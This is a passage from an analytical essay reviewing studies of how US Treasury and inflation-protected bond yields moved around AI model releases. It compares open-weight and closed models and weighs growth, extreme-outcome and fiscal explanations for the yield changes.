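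The split by forecasts is the best evidence linking the falls to AI news. A chance overlap between release dates and falling yields would not normally put nearly all of the effect in the releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Ranking the releases by how far they moved forecasts is a more direct test. In the 15-day window, larger moves towards an earlier forecast date went with larger falls in yields. The correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, and the corrected p-value for all the bonds was 0.003. In the 30-day window, the correlation fell to 0.22 and the p-value rose to 0.441.

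Even the 15-day result looks stronger than it is, because the ranking test treats the 30 releases as separate cases although some of their windows overlap. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini came out on consecutive days in January 2025. Their 15-day windows share 29 of 30 daily changes, so the two releases almost certainly have similar changes in both yields and forecasts.

Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around either group of releases, apart from short periods early in the window. This is only weak evidence that shareholders learned nothing, because share prices are volatile. If a share typically moves 3% a day, its average change across 30 separate 60-day windows will typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance.

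Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast later, which is odd if investors were reacting to the speed of progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, because after that forecasters were so confident that the probability could hardly rise further.

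### The opposite result for open-weight models

Nearly all of the four companies' flagship models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones released between late 2022 and August 2025. The open-weight models came mainly from Meta, the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

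| 30-year bonds, 15 trading days after release | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury yield | down 13 to 18 basis points | up 11 to 15 basis points |
| TIPS yield | down 7 to 10 basis points | up 7 to 9 basis points |

Pooling the two kinds of release gave an effect close to zero. The rise in yields after open-weight releases is the less certain half of the result, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between the two kinds was much more robust, at 27 to 30 basis points for Treasuries, with a p-value below 0.01.

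Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China, so the difference between open and closed releases might reflect something other than licensing. Björkegren also split the releases by Arena score, distance from the best model of the time, whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later, and whether open-weight models were Chinese. None of these splits mattered much. Testing five splits makes it more likely that one shows a pattern by luck, but the p-value for the licensing split stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by five.

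His finding on forecasts conflicts with that of Andrews and Farboodi, who got their clearest result by splitting releases according to forecasts. The samples may explain part of the conflict, since his included many open-weight models and ended before the last releases of 2025. Among his releases of closed models, yields did fall further when forecasters moved their dates earlier, but the estimate was very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, the falls around good-news releases became less significant.

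Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if yields really move in opposite directions after their release, investors are reacting to more than how capable AI has become, perhaps to who will profit from it. Björkegren also suggests that open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and borrowing to do so would push yields up.

De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, describe how borrowing to pay for AI adds to the supply of long-term bonds that investors must absorb. This may already have affected yields. According to Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), Treasury yields were higher in June 2026 than at the start of the year, partly because of bond sales to pay for AI. By September long-term yields were at multiyear highs, but MSCI's *The Limits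 of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that AI companies' bonds had begun to pay noticeably more than Treasuries, so the two compete less directly for the same buyers.

### Lower growth or fewer extreme outcomes

An earlier version of the research, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), gave a gloomier account of the falling yields. It used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, including some from DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that releases had led investors to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both, and that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic. Andrews had thought that growth expectations might rise, and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. Marginal Revolution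 posted the abstract of the next version and answered the question in its title with "No".

Andrews and Farboodi had expected yields to move more than usual around releases, in no consistent direction. In the 2025 version, the moves were instead of ordinary size but more often downwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that releases bring unusual amounts of news. For ten-year Treasuries in the 15-day window, the p-value was 0.032 for the average change and 0.341 for the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

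The July 2026 version still includes the pessimistic reading and quantifies it. Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS to estimate the real interest rate investors expected for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead. Around the average release, it fell by about 0.098 percentage points more than on other dates. If investors had changed only their view of growth, this would mean they cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, assuming the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. If they had changed only their view of extreme outcomes, it would mean they cut their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of an abundance that makes money worthless, by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates more at longer horizons, but the data don't show this pattern.

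Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly risk of an extreme outcome, and neither is believable on its own. Investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect about 0.5%, but the average ten-year forecast of banks and consultancies had barely changed by September 2025. A yearly risk of 2.93% amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years, so investors would have had to consider an extreme outcome more likely than not when ChatGPT appeared, and then dismiss the possibility entirely by the end of 2025.

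Comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones (TIPS) gives another reason to doubt that investors changed only their view of extreme outcomes. An ordinary bond and a TIPS bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a 10% chance of extinction would cut both prices by 10% and leave their ratio unchanged. But ordinary bonds rose relative to TIPS around releases, with marginal significance at maturities of nine years or more, so something else must have changed too. Investors may have come to expect lower long-run inflation.

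Yields can also fall even when investors expect more growth. The gains may go to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds become poorer, as in Maresca's second model, or wealthy households may save much of what they gain, as Caballero argues. Both explanations depend on AI making shareholders richer, so they would be more convincing if share prices had clearly risen around the releases.

### Whether AI makes government debt safer

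Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields fall on good AI news because faster growth would improve the government's finances. Investors would then consider its debt safer and accept a lower return. In their account, owning a Treasury bond is therefore a bet on productivity.

Growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. As incomes rise, people move into higher tax brackets, while spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Kung and colleagues calculate the effect of slower growth using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

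They then value the debt as the sum of all future budget surpluses before interest payments, discounted to today.

| | Current forecast | With 0.1 points of extra yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Surpluses over the next 30 years | −$12.5 trillion | −$11.2 trillion |
| Surpluses after that | $44.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion |
| Value of the debt | $32.1 trillion | $33.4 trillion |

The gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value. Kung and colleagues estimate that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in, though elsewhere in the essay they give 101. They assume that faster growth would also raise real interest rates, and without that offset the gain would be $2.5 trillion. With half a percentage point of extra growth, federal debt would reach about 124% of national output in 2055 instead of 172%.

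This reading requires much smaller changes in belief. Kung and colleagues looked at 17 releases and found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over the fifteen days around a release. At 70 basis points for each 0.1 points of growth, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release. Thirty such revisions would add up to about 0.4 points, which is optimistic but not absurd.

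Kung and colleagues' budget figures are inconsistent. Revenue losses of $572 billion less savings of $43 billion should widen the deficit by $529 billion, but they give $388 billion. The lower figure is closer to the Congressional Budget Office's range. In its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the worst of four adverse scenarios adds $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036, which are projected to total $24.4 trillion. The valuation also depends entirely on surpluses after 2055, which Kung and colleagues set so that the total matches the debt's current market value.

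Congress could also give the gains away, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists other ways the gains could be offset. AI could raise pension costs by lengthening lives, put people out of work, shift income from wages to more lightly taxed capital, raise interest rates and set off an arms race. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore study faster productivity growth together with job losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income going to capital.

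Market prices offer only limited support for the fiscal reading. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring US debt against default, which should have fallen if investors thought a default had become less likely. If investors thought the government had become less likely to inflate its debts away, ordinary Treasury yields should have fallen much more than TIPS yields, because TIPS already protect against inflation. Yet TIPS yields fell clearly around the good-news releases. The remaining explanations are a lower premium for holding long-term bonds or a higher price for the convenience of Treasuries, and both are hard to measure.

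Foreign bond yields could help separate the explanations. If releases make investors expect less growth everywhere, yields on German and Japanese government bonds should fall too. If releases mainly improve the American budget, US yields should fall by more than those of countries with less debt. Growth surveys from shortly before and after major releases would also help, since forecasts should fall under the pessimistic reading and rise under the fiscal one. Neither reading explains why yields would rise after open-weight releases, unless investors think those models have the opposite effect on growth or lead companies to borrow much more.

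### A change in yields is not a forecast

An event study can measure how much investors' beliefs changed, but not what they believed before. Suppose a release leads investors to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome from 0.1% to 0.2%. By the interest-rate formula, yields rise by ten basis points. They rise by the same amount if the estimate goes from 3.0% to 3.1%. Over 30 years, the new estimates imply a 6% chance of the outcome in the first case and a 61% chance in the second.

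The method also misses what investors learn between releases from company results, research papers or their own use of the models. If the falls in yields are real, bond investors treat a new AI model as news about the economy as a whole. But a fall of ten basis points is consistent with a forecast of slower growth, faster growth or a safer world.
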